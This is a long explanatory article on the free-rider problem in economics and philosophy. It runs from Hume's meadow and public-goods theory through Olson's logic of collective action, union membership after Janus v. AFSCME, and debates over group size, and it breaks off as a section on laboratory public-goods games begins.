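# The free-rider problem: when many small defections add up to collective failure

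## What a free-rider problem is

A free-rider problem arises when a group would gain if its members contributed to something shared, but each member has an incentive to let the others contribute. As a result, the group may not produce the good efficiently. Contributing can mean paying money, doing work, or holding back, as when a factory limits its smoke or a fishing crew limits its catch. Game theorists call withholding a contribution "defecting."

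The Scottish philosopher David Hume described such a problem in *Of the Origin of Government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each can easily learn what the other intends and sees that the whole project will stop if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand owners could never do the same. They would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, since each would look for an excuse to avoid the expense and "lay the whole burden on others". His remedy was government, because magistrates share in their subjects' prosperity and gain nothing from any one man's shirking, so they can make sure the work is done.

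### A thousand households

Suppose that a thousand households own Hume's meadow and each can choose to pay 100 towards draining it. Each payment improves the land by an amount worth 0.30 to every household, including the payer. If m households pay, each of them gains 0.30m − 100, while each household that defects gains 0.30m. Every household therefore gains 200 (300 − 100) if they all pay, and nothing if none do.

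Paying costs a household 100 and brings it 0.30. Defecting therefore saves it 99.70, however many of the other 999 households pay. If every household defects for this reason, each saves 99.70 through its own decision and loses 299.70 through the decisions of the others.

Garrett Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, lists three conditions that tend to produce this outcome, and the village meets them all. What a member receives depends mainly on what others contribute (299.70 of the 300). A contribution probably costs the member more than it returns to that member. And one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. Hume's two neighbours differ because if one refuses to work, the other stops too. Cullity also quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who made the same point about restraint in 1916: if everyone but one person refrains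 from some harmful act, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than his share of the loss.

If 333 households pay 100 each, each payer gets back 99.90 and loses 0.10. If 334 pay, each gets back 100.20 and gains 0.20. The smallest worthwhile coalition is therefore 334, the lowest number of contributors at which contributors do better than if nobody had contributed. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who labelled the number k in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). A contract among 334 households would leave every signatory better off, even with 666 others enjoying the drains for nothing. It would still need enforcing, since any signatory who broke it would save 99.70.

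In the village, k does not depend on the number of households. If a second thousand moved in and each payment still brought every household 0.30, 334 payers would still break even. Schelling gives the similar example of a lighthouse, where the shipowners need only enough partners to spread the cost thinly, however many other ships use the light. His opposite example is whaling, where the number of boats outside the agreement matters most, because if enough of them hunt without limit, whalers who limit their catch cannot gain by it, no matter how many of them there are.

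### Public goods and common-pool resources

A villager gains by defecting only because he gets the dry land anyway. Economists describe this with two properties of goods. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep non-payers away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces these ideas to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 singled out goods that everyone can consume without leaving less for others, and Richard Musgrave, who proposed excludability as a criterion a few years later.

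A public good is neither rivalrous nor, at any practical cost, excludable. National defence and street lighting are the usual examples. Private goods, such as food and clothes, are both. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, is excludable but not rivalrous, at least until the seats run out. A common-pool resource, such as a stock of fish in the sea, is rivalrous but hard to exclude people from. Hume's meadow includes both a public good and a common-pool resource. The drainage is a public good for the owners, since one family's use of the dry ground takes nothing from another's. The grass is a common-pool resource, since what one cow eats is no longer there for the others.

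A good can move between these classes as technology and law change. Analogue radio was a public good because broadcasters could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but digital encoding gave them an easy way to do so. Free-rider problems are not limited to public goods. Overuse of a commons is a free-rider problem because the good that restraint would secure is a lasting stock. Cullity adds tax-funded health care, where a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another and the hospital could turn away people who haven't paid, yet people still have reason to evade the tax.

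### What the group should compare, and what each member compares

How much of a public good is worth having? Samuelson's condition of 1954 is that the group should go on adding to the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A marginal benefit is what one member would give up for one more unit of the good, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce. The marginal benefits are added together because everyone uses the same unit. A loaf of bread benefits only the person who eats it, so only that person's valuation has to match the price. In *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, Prajapati (2025) derives the condition for a two-person economy by making one person as well off as possible while holding the other's welfare fixed. Any arrangement that violates the condition could be changed to make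 one person better off without making anyone else worse off.

In the village, each payment costs 100 and brings 0.30 to each of a thousand households, or 300 in all. Every payment does as much good as the last, so the benefit always exceeds the cost and all thousand payments are worth making. If later drains helped less than early ones, the village should stop at the payment that brought each household just 0.10, because the total benefit would then be 100, the same as the cost.

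A household looking after itself instead compares its own 0.30 with the 100, leaving out the 299.70 that goes to its neighbours. That omission causes the free-rider problem, and a household can do this without any mistake or malice.

People may still contribute something, but too little. Prajapati gives the example of two roommates who each divide ten hours a week between cleaning a shared room and reading. Each gets satisfaction x^(1/3) · y^(2/3), where x is the total hours of cleaning by all roommates and y is the hours that roommate spends reading. If they choose selfishly, they clean for two hours each, but the efficient amount is three hours and twenty minutes each. With n roommates, the selfish amount falls to 10/(2n + 1) hours each, while the efficient amount stays the same. Ten selfish roommates would each clean for under half an hour, for a total of less than five hours a week, when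 the efficient total is more than thirty-three.

### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. The roommates are at an equilibrium when each cleans for two hours. In the village, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, because whenever anyone pays, some payer could save 99.70 by stopping.

The village is a large version of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. *Public Goods* gives an example with the same structure, in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains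 25. If one pays for it alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not paying, and the same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they go without a station that would have left both better off.

With more than two players the definition needs more care, because "the others" may now be divided. Schelling proposed four conditions for a many-person prisoner's dilemma:

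- Everyone faces the same two options with the same payoffs.
- One option is dominant, meaning that it is better for the individual whatever the others do.
- Whichever option a person takes, that person is better off the more of the others take the dominated one.
- There is some number k, greater than one, such that k or more people taking the dominated option do better than if they had all taken the dominant one.

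The village satisfies all four, with paying as the dominated option and k at 334.

Cullity argues that a free-rider problem need not be a many-person prisoner's dilemma. When millions of people pay for a police force, each may have an incentive to enjoy its protection without paying. But if there were no police, the same person might do best by joining a local group of vigilantes. Not contributing is then better when many contribute and worse when few do, so it is not a dominant choice, though the incentive to shirk still threatens the force that exists. Prajapati likens the roommates to the prisoner's dilemma, and their outcome is similarly inefficient, but they have no dominant choice either. By Prajapati's equations, a roommate will clean for three hours and twenty minutes if the other never cleans, and not at all if the other cleans for five hours. Schelling came to think that the prisoner's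 dilemma deserved no special status in large groups. He cared about the wider class of situations in which people acting separately settle on an outcome that they could all improve on together. In some of these, people need only a shared expectation that the others will switch, since the better outcome holds once they reach it. In others, including the village, they need enforcement or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

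A free-rider problem can occur whether or not the shared good is provided. If 900 households pay and 100 do not, the drains exist and a hundred free riders use them. If nobody pays, there are no drains and, strictly, no free riders, because there is nothing to use without paying. Cullity treats both cases as forms of one problem, but the losses differ greatly. The village loses 20,000 of its possible net gain of 200,000 in the first case and all of it in the second.

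### Four ways in which contributions combine

A hundred defectors do so little damage here because the amount of the good depends on the sum of the payments. Other goods can have a different production function, which is the rule that turns contributions into an amount of the good. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates three such rules with the walls of a city. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall that everybody builds, the sum of their efforts counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over at the lowest point, the smallest effort counts, and the good is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the largest effort counts, and the good is a best-shot good. Contributions to the radio station also add up, but they produce nothing until they reach a certain total, and then they produce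 a whole station.

With a threshold rule, each household's payment is still 100 and its full benefit still 300, but the drains work only if 95 per cent of households, 950 of them, have paid.

| Production function | Benefit to each household if all 1,000 pay | Benefit to each if 100 defect | Defections that remove more than half the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 300 | 270 | 501 |
| Threshold of 950 | 300 | 0 | 51 |
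| Weakest link | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |

With the same hundred defectors, the village loses a tenth of the benefit under the first rule, all of it under the second and third, and none under the fourth. Under the weakest-link rule, the first defector eliminates the whole benefit, and the other ninety-nine do no further damage. Under the best-shot rule, a single payment is enough for everybody, so the village would waste 99,900 if all thousand paid.

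The rule also changes the incentives. Under the threshold rule, a contribution is pivotal if, given what the others do, the village gets the good with it but not without it. When exactly 950 households pay, every payment is pivotal, because a household that stopped would save 100 and lose 300. That makes 950 payers a Nash equilibrium, alongside the one in which nobody pays. When all thousand pay, no payment is pivotal, and each household has a reason to stop. Fifty can stop without affecting the drainage, but the fifty-first ends it. Once a hundred have stopped, again no payment is pivotal, since one more would bring the number only to 901, and each of the hundred can truthfully say that paying would not have saved the drains.

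Of the rules in the table, the weakest-link rule gives people the least reason to defect, even though it looks the most fragile. The smallest effort sets the level for all, so nobody can ride on the efforts of others. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Michael Brooks reproduces a two-person version in which contributing costs each player 1 and each receives 2 if both contribute. Contributing is the better choice if the other player contributes and the worse one otherwise, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It has two equilibria in which the players match each other and a third in which they choose at random. In Varian's model, when all members have the same costs and benefits, the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is also the social optimum, however large the group. Under the sum rule, equilibrium effort stays constant as the group grows while optimal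 effort rises, so the shortfall widens.

This good news depends on people being alike and settling at the best equilibrium. Varian shows that when costs differ, the most reluctant member sets the level, and larger groups become less reliable because they are more likely to contain someone very reluctant. Brooks has a more basic doubt about how often the weakest-link rule applies. Its standard illustration is an island imagined by Jack Hirshleifer, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea dyke and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Brooks points out that an islander could build a dyke all the way round his own land and stay dry whatever his neighbours did. People can get round many supposed weakest links in a similar way, though it usually costs more than cooperating would.

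Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer tested this difference in incentives in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Participants chose in sequence under each of the three rules in Varian's list. As theory predicts, they free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer offer this as one reason why people free ride far less than predicted by the traditional theory, which assumes contributions are added together.

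In Hume's meadow example, the two neighbours differ from the thousand owners in production function as well as in number. If either neighbour fails to do his part, the project is abandoned, so the pair is a weakest-link group. If a thousand owners were each responsible for one section of a single drain, and any gap would flood the field, each would have as strong a reason to do his part as either neighbour had, provided he trusted the other 999.

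Defection is systemic when many acts together deprive the group of the good, or of most of its value, although no single act would have done so. Defection by a hundred people is systemic under the threshold of 950, but not under the sum rule, where each remaining payer still gains 170, or under best shot. A weakest-link failure also falls outside the definition, because one defector is enough to cause it.

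The table assumes a fixed number of defectors, but in practice the number may grow. Hume wrote in the same section of the *Treatise* that another person's injustice leads me to imitate it. It also gives me a new reason to be unjust, since I would be the dupe of my own integrity if I alone kept to a rule that others ignored. If the first hundred defectors in the village lead others to defect in this way, the sum rule gives only partial protection. Once fewer than 334 households are paying, those households are worse off than if nobody had ever paid.

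## Labour unions and Olson's logic of collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a general theory of why large groups fail where Hume's two neighbours succeed. He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational, want the same thing and agree on how to get it. Social scientists had commonly assumed that they would, much as one person pursues his own interest. Olson's main example was the labour union. The higher wages and shorter hours a union wins go to everyone in the workplace, including those who paid no dues and worked through the strike, so each worker has a reason to leave the dues and the striking to colleagues.

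### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson began by asking when a single member would buy the good for the whole group. One of his examples is a group of property owners who want a tax cut and have to lobby for it. Let V be the value of the cut to all the owners together, C the cost of the lobbying, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular owner. If he pays for the whole campaign himself, he gains

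F × V − C

Both V and C depend on how large a cut the owners seek. He will go on paying for a larger one until his share of the group's extra gain equals the extra cost:

F × (marginal gain to the group) = marginal cost

That equation gives the amount he would buy if he bought any. He will buy some only if he comes out ahead at that amount, which means that F × V must be greater than C, or

F > C / V

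Suppose the tax cut is worth 1,000,000 to the owners and the lobbying costs 50,000. C / V is then 0.05, so any owner who gets more than 5% of the gain will pay for the campaign alone if nobody else does.

| Group of owners | Largest share (F) | That owner's benefit | Result of paying the 50,000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal owners | 0.1 | 100,000 | Gains 50,000 |
| A thousand equal owners | 0.001 | 1,000 | Loses 49,000 |
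| A thousand owners, one with a tenth of the gain | 0.1 | 100,000 | Gains 50,000 |

The last group is a hundred times as large as the first, but it gets its tax cut in the same way. The owner of the great estate pays, and the other 999 receive about 901 each without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he suspected it explained some complaints about burden-sharing in military alliances.

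Even a group that gets the good usually gets too little of it. Suppose one of the ten equal owners has paid for the campaign, and spending another 20,000 would make the tax cut worth 100,000 more. The group would gain 80,000, but that owner would get back only 10,000 of the 20,000. Anyone who receives only part of the gain will stop spending before the group reaches the amount that satisfies Samuelson's condition.

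The same thing can happen with two people. Olson's example is a tenant farmer who gives the landlord a share of the crop but buys all the fertiliser. If the share is half, the tenant will stop buying fertiliser when another dollar spent on it adds less than two dollars to the value of the crop. They can solve this by splitting the fertiliser bill in the same proportion as the crop, since each then compares half the cost with half the benefit.

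### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. The ten equal owners are a privileged group, and so are the thousand owners who include one with a great estate. Olson thought such a group would presumably get its good, but this was not certain, because each member might hold out in the belief that another would pay. He doubted that they would keep making that mistake for long.

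In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, but members notice whether the others contribute. Thirty equal owners would receive 33,333 each, too little for any of them to spend 50,000. Two of them could split the cost and each net 8,333, but they would first have to agree, and each would prefer that some other pair paid. If members are already sharing the cost and one stops, the others' bills rise noticeably and they may stop too. A member who foresees this may keep paying, or he may gamble that the others will carry on without him. Olson thought theory could not determine which he would do.

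A group is *latent* if no member's choice noticeably affects any other member, so that nobody has a reason to react to it. If a thousand equal owners shared the campaign, each would pay 50 and receive 1,000. But if the tax cut grows in proportion to the money spent, one owner's 50 adds 1,000 to the total, of which he receives 1. Olson concluded that a latent group will not provide itself with the good at all unless someone coerces its members or offers them something else for contributing. He did not think that a ballot of pledges would solve this problem.

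Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit, so whatever the group provides falls further short of the best amount. A few members are also less likely to gain enough together to pay the cost for everyone. And the costs of organising rise, since more people have to find each other, bargain and set up an office before they can buy anything. For example, among the thousand equal owners, the smallest worthwhile coalition is 51, because 51 owners together receive 51,000 and the campaign costs 50,000. If recruiting them costs more than 1,000, that coalition is not worth forming.

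Much of this depends on the word "noticeable", which can refer to how much a member's contribution changes anyone's benefit or to whether people can see who contributed and respond to it. A contribution that does almost nothing for anyone may still be easy to see if the treasurer pins a list of payers to the wall. Olson recognised this and defined noticeability by what the members of a group know, but he said he knew of no group that had done much to increase it beyond improving information. He also saw that his theory would be true by definition if he defined large groups as those in which no contribution is noticeable. He therefore rested it on an empirical hypothesis, which he called "surely reasonable", that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit.

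Olson said that the argument holds for unselfish people too. He argued that a farmer who cared only about other farmers would not cut his own output to raise the price of wheat, because none of them would notice the difference. Olson compared a farmer who did cut his output to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This argument is much less convincing than the one from self-interest. In Hume's meadow, no household would notice what one payment adds to its land, but the thousand households together gain three times what the payer spent. A household that gave its neighbours' interests the same weight as its own would have good reason to pay.

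### Selective incentives and the closed shop

Olson argued that members of a latent group need a selective incentive to contribute because the good itself gives them no reason to do so. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed, and it must outweigh the burden of contributing for that person. Fines, insurance policies and the approval of friends can all be selective incentives. Olson thought that social pressure worked only among people who know one another, so a large organisation could use it only if it was a federation of small groups. Guilt would also count, since it troubles only those who fail to contribute. But Olson refused to explain any of his cases by moral motives, arguing that nobody can verify them and that relying on them could make the theory untestable.

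Olson found selective incentives throughout the history of unions. The earliest American unions were small, local bodies of builders, printers and shoemakers, although unions would seem to have had more to do in large factories. A small union could form voluntarily and then make membership compulsory. In 1805 the shoemakers' union of New York forbade its members to work for anyone who employed non-union shoemakers. Such arrangements became known as the closed shop, in which an employer hires only union members, and the union shop, in which anyone hired has to join.

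Some unions offered benefits as well. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, paid its members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions sold accident insurance when many insurers would not cover railwaymen. Olson thought that by the 1960s government social security and private insurers had taken away most of the appeal of such schemes, and that American unions depended mainly on compulsion. About 95 per cent of unionised workers worked under arrangements that made membership hard to avoid.

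Workers are especially tempted to defect during a strike. Strikers earn nothing, but anyone who keeps working is still paid, and the employer may raise his wage because labour is short. Olson saw this as the reason for coercive picket lines and for much of the violence in American labour history.

Olson also pointed to the timing of union growth. Between 1897 and 1904, membership rose from 447,000 to 2,072,000, while the number of strikes for union recognition reportedly rose from 140 to 748 a year. Membership grew by 55 per cent in 1937, two years after the Wagner Act obliged employers to bargain with any union that won a majority vote and expressly allowed the closed shop. Olson rightly called this evidence suggestive rather than definitive, since labour shortages and friendly laws help unions attract voluntary members as well as win compulsory membership.

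### Empty meetings and one-sided ballots

Olson's most interesting evidence is the contrast between union members' low attendance at meetings and workers' overwhelming votes for compulsory membership. In the local branches that Leonard Sayles and George Strauss studied in the early 1950s, fewer than 5 per cent of members often turned up to meetings. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a union shop, where membership was compulsory, only if a majority of all eligible workers, not just of those who voted, approved it in a secret ballot. The bill's sponsors apparently expected many workers to vote against compulsory membership. Unions won all but four of 664 elections in the first four months and 97 per cent of elections over the first four years, authorising 44,795 union shops. Congress dropped the requirement in 1951.

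Olson argued that a self-interested worker who wants a union will still skip its meetings, so empty meetings did not prove, as critics of unions claimed, that workers did not really want one. Suppose a thousand workers face the same payoffs as the villagers. A worker who pays dues voluntarily loses 99.70, but compulsory dues would leave him 200 better off because the other 999 would pay too. It is therefore in his interest to avoid paying until the ballot and then vote for compulsory dues. Olson compared him to a citizen who votes for higher taxes and then pays as little tax as the law allows.

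Attendance at union meetings poses the same problem. Hjalmer Rosen and R. A. Hudson Rosen surveyed a district of the machinists' union where attendance had collapsed after the union stopped fining absentees. Only 29 per cent of members were satisfied with the turnout, and members complained about it more than about anything else in the survey. The Rosens thought this inconsistent, since the members could have solved the problem by going. But one member's attendance would have made little difference to the turnout. Each member wanted both a full hall and a free evening, and he could stay at home and still get almost all the benefit of a strong union.

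The ballots are weaker evidence than the 97 per cent suggests, because unions had to petition for each election and had little reason to do so where they expected to lose. Self-interest is also a better explanation of how the workers voted than of why they voted at all. An abstention counted in effect as a vote against, so the unions needed a large turnout. They got it, even though one ballot would hardly ever have changed the result. Marking a ballot takes far less effort than sitting through a meeting, so perhaps a slight preference or sense of duty was enough.

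### What happened when paying became optional

Olson predicted that if workers are as self-interested as consumers and businessmen, enforcing state "right-to-work" laws "would bring about the death of trade unions." These laws forbid unions and employers from agreeing to make everyone in a workplace pay the union.

In 2018 the US Supreme Court in effect imposed such a rule on every state and local government. American unions have a legal duty to represent all the workers in a bargaining unit fairly, including those who refuse to join. Many states had therefore let public-sector unions charge non-members a "fair-share" or agency fee. *Life After Janus* (Tang, 2019) describes the reasoning that, without the fee, even a keen supporter of the union would have reason to enjoy its services without paying. The Court had accepted such fees for four decades before striking them down in *Janus v. AFSCME*,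 a case brought by Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee who objected to paying the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees.

The political scientist DiSalvo points out that the old fee also gave workers a strong incentive to join. Since they had to pay the union anyway, usually only those with ideological objections stayed out. After *Janus*, members could leave and save all their dues while still being covered by the union contract. By Olson's reasoning, most members should have left.

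Very few members left in the first year. Using federal reports, Ballotpedia (2019) found that membership of the largest teachers' union, the National Education Association, fell by about 2.4 per cent between 2017 and 2018, to 3 million. AFSCME's fell by about 6 per cent, to 1.3 million. Each union's earlier total included about 100,000 fee payers, who had never joined and who stopped paying once the Court allowed it. They account for most or all of the decline. The American Federation of Teachers said it had lost 84,600 fee payers but gained 88,500 members. The Mackinac Center, which encourages public employees to consider leaving their unions, reports that claim but argues that the losses since then have been significant and prolonged.

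Payroll records are more exact. Bagchi (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus*, used records from 17 state governments and 376 local ones to compare the number of people paying dues in each later year with the number in June 2018. By 2021 it had fallen by 9 per cent in the average government, and by 15 per cent when governments were weighted by membership. Bagchi, in *The Impact of Ending Mandatory Union Fees*, used 400 jurisdictions in 21 states and put the fall at between 8.9 and 13.4 per cent. At least three-quarters of that fall came from the automatic end of agency fees, so at most two or three in every hundred payers chose to leave.

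The lack of a control group of states that *Janus* left unaffected weakens the design, which compares the same governments before and after the ruling. Bagchi found no downward trend before the ruling, which helps, but the pandemic also disrupted public employment during these years. Adjusting for the number of employees reduces the estimated decline from 15 to 13.5 per cent.

*Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (Lizzeri, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, uses a national household survey from 2002 to 2025 in a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in free riding in 23 jurisdictions that the *Janus* ruling affected with the change over the same period in a control group of 22 states where public employees already had right-to-work laws before 2002. Free riding hardly changed for five years after the ruling, then rose. By the fiscal years 2024 to 2026,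 it was 3.05 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

The survey shows no change in the years when the payrolls show a loss of about a tenth, probably because the survey records whether people are members, not whether they pay. Someone who paid an agency fee before *Janus* and nothing afterwards was a non-member both times. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. The people who had already refused to join stopped paying at once, and almost everyone else stayed, at least at first.

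#### The 2025 figures

The official figures also count members rather than payers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) gives 14.7 million union members in 2025 and 16.5 million workers whom unions represented. The other 1.8 million had a union contract but said that they did not belong to a union. (The figures are averages over eleven months, because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.)

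The 1.8 million should not all be counted as free riders. McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz (2026), in *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, note that in states without right-to-work laws, private-sector workers who decline to join may still have to pay a fee towards the cost of representing them, and those who pay it are contributing. Others may believe, as Janus did, that the union does not benefit them, and a person who would rather not have a good is not enjoying it at others' expense. Some may never have thought about joining, or may have misunderstood the interviewer's question, and the survey does not ask for reasons.

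About 89 per cent of workers with a union contract were members, so even if all the rest were free riders, they would be a small minority. In the public sector, where no one had been required to pay union fees for seven years, 32.9 per cent of workers were members and 36.4 per cent had a contract, so about nine in ten of those with a contract had joined. The proportion was slightly lower in the private sector, about 87 per cent, although many states still allow compulsory fees there.

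Free riding by workers who are covered by a union contract but don't join the union cannot explain much of the long decline of American unions, because most non-members have no such contract. The share of workers who belong to a union fell from 20.1 per cent in 1983 to 10.0 per cent in 2025. If every covered non-member had joined, the 2025 figure would have been 11.2 per cent.

#### State laws and the reasons for staying

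Unions also survive in the twenty-six states with right-to-work laws. Membership is low in many of these states, including Texas, Georgia and the Carolinas, but simply comparing states cannot show how much of this the laws caused, because states with weak unions are more likely to pass such laws. *Janus* is a better test because a court imposed it on states that had not chosen it. Olson thought that the right-to-work laws of his time were seldom enforced, so unions' survival in those states in 1965 did not trouble him. The survival of public-sector unions after 2018 is harder to explain with his theory.

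Several things may have kept members paying. Members stay in by default, and leaving usually takes a decision and some paperwork. If inertia matters, losses should build up slowly as people retire and new employees have to decide for themselves, which would fit the late rise in Lizzeri's estimates. DiSalvo (Manhattan Institute, 2022) credits how unions had already organised themselves and the new state laws that helped them keep members. DiSalvo also reports an exception, an AFSCME council in Washington State where the share of represented employees who paid dues fell from 95.8 per cent in June 2018 to 64.7 per cent within four years.

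Loyalty to colleagues seems to have mattered as well. Bagchi found smaller losses among teachers, police officers and firefighters, who have traditionally been strongly attached to their unions. Losses were about twice as large in state governments as in local ones, and at both levels they were heavier where membership was larger. Olson would have expected this, since he thought social pressure works best in small groups. But local governments also employ most of the teachers, police officers and firefighters, so the difference between state and local losses may be due as much to occupation as to size.

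The defections after *Janus* were not systemic, because a union that loses a tenth of its payers loses only roughly a tenth of its income, and its contract stays in force. It is uncertain whether unions also lost bargaining power. Bagchi found no noticeable effect on wages. Lizzeri estimated that government workers' pay fell by about 3 per cent. The missing dues do not seem to have caused this fall, since most of it came within a year, before free riding had risen, and it was no larger where the predicted loss of union revenue was greater. Lizzeri's explanation is that governments expected unions to lose political influence and held down pay in advance.

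### Group size and the cost of the good

Olson's claim about size has also met a theoretical objection, which his own tax-cut example can illustrate. The ten equal owners received 100,000 each and the thousand received 1,000 each because the total stayed at 1,000,000. But each owner's saving need not shrink when more owners qualify for a tax cut. If a thousand owners each save 100,000, V is 100,000,000 and F is 0.001. F × V is still 100,000, so any one of them would still gain by paying for the 50,000 campaign alone. The fall in F exactly cancels the rise in V, so the size of the group does not affect the result of Olson's inequality.

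In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell centred their criticism on this point. They argued that size hurts a group when the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department whose members must share any computer terminal that one of them buys. A 500-dollar terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten, but only a hundredth in a department of a hundred. Buying one is therefore worthwhile only if she values full access at more than 5,000 dollars in the small department, or more than 50,000 in the large one.

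Many of the things that groups campaign for, such as a new law, cost about the same to lobby for however many people they will help. Economists call this *jointness of supply*. Olson acknowledged in a footnote that most of the goods he discussed had this property to a large degree, but he did not work out what that meant for his argument. In another footnote he allowed that a large group might get a little of a good whose cost stayed constant as the group grew, but he dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial".

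With jointness, a larger group can have an advantage because it is more likely to include somebody who cares enough and can afford to pay. Oliver and Marwell give the example of connecting a computer centre to an international network when one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee. A centre with ten users has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. With a hundred users the chance is about 60 per cent, and with a thousand it is almost certain. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. If the amounts users will give towards a 125-dollar program vary around an average of 5 dollars, the 20 most generous people in a group of a hundred can buy it. In a group of ten thousand, 16 are enough, because more people will give 8 or 9 dollars.

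These calculations assume that each person is willing to give a fixed amount. They leave out the temptation to wait for someone else, which grows with the number of possible donors. When the power fails in a large neighbourhood, many people assume that somebody else has rung the electricity company. Oliver and Marwell reply that the company still gets more calls from a large neighbourhood than from a small one, even if a smaller proportion of the residents ring. But a phone call is very cheap, and ten people who could each pay a network fee have much more to gain by waiting.

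In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray trace the usual compromise back to John Chamberlin's work in 1974. In this view, each member always does less as the group grows, but the group's total effort rises if the good is purely public and falls if the members have to divide it. Esteban and Ray argue that larger groups can do better even when members divide the prize, depending on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome to the person making it.

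A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each hour of lobbying is worth 400 to a group, which divides the proceeds equally. An hour's work brings the person who does it 100 in a group of four, but only 25 in a group of sixteen. Suppose also that the free time given up for one more hour is worth the square of the hours already worked, because people have less and less time to spare. Members of the small group will each stop after ten hours, when the next hour of free time is worth 100, and members of the large group after five, when it is worth 25. The four work 40 hours in total and the sixteen work 80. The large group does more because it has four times as many members, each working half as long, and the first hours are the easiest to spare.

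If the cost rises slowly, the result reverses. If it rises with the square root of the hours worked and again reaches 100 at ten hours, the four still work 40 hours in total, but the sixteen each stop after less than forty minutes and work ten hours in total.

In Esteban and Ray's own model, rival groups compete for the prize. If costs rise at least as steeply as the square of a person's total effort, larger groups are more likely to win, however private the prize. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups do better only if the prize is partly public, and the slower the rise, the more public it must be. Esteban and Ray suggest that costs typically rise steeply for people who contribute time, since nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, and for poor people, who cannot easily borrow. They would therefore expect broad movements to campaign over welfare and job training, and narrow lobbies, which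 mostly spend money, to campaign over tariffs.

Esteban and Ray's result depends on an assumption that does not suit union dues. In their model, the first moment of effort is no burden, so everyone contributes at least a little. But a worker usually cannot join a union for a few pence. If his dues bring him far less than they cost, he has no financial reason to pay, and adding more workers in the same position just makes a larger group in which nobody pays. The argument is more relevant to the time a member might spend handing out leaflets.

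Olson's broadest claim, "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", is therefore false as a general law. It holds when more users make the good more expensive, or when members divide a fixed benefit and their costs do not rise steeply. The weaker claim that larger groups fall further short of what they should have holds in more cases. If a good is equally useful to everyone and costs no more to supply to a thousand people than to ten, the larger group may get as much as the smaller one and still have a greater shortfall, as in Varian's model of the sum rule.

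Olson's account of the individual's incentive also holds. A public employee's dues have almost no effect on that employee's own wages, so the wages alone give no reason to pay. But Olson was wrong about how many people would stop paying for that reason. The union figures cannot show how much group size alone affects that choice, because large and small workplaces differ in many other ways. Experimenters can test this more directly by changing group size while keeping each member's return from contributing the same.

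## Laboratory groups of four to a hundred people

Experimenters usually study free riding with a simple game. Four people each receive 20 tokens, worth a little money, and privately decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the person who contributed it. If g is a player's own contribution and G is the group's total, that player finishes with

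20 − g + 0.4G

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor finishes with | Each free rider finishes with |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| All four | 32 | – |

Each contributed token returns 0.4 to each of the four players, including its owner, for a total of 1.6. Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return, or individual return. Players face a free-rider problem when this return is below 1, so that a player earns more by keeping a token, and above 1 divided by the number of players, so that the group gains from each contribution. The thousand households in Hume's meadow play the same game with an individual return of 0.003. In the four-player game, the smallest worthwhile coalition is three, since two contributors would finish with only 16 each, less than the 20 they started with.

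Players who cared only about their own money would contribute nothing, even if they played a known number of rounds. They would have no reason to contribute in the last round, so they could gain nothing by encouraging cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Why contributions decay

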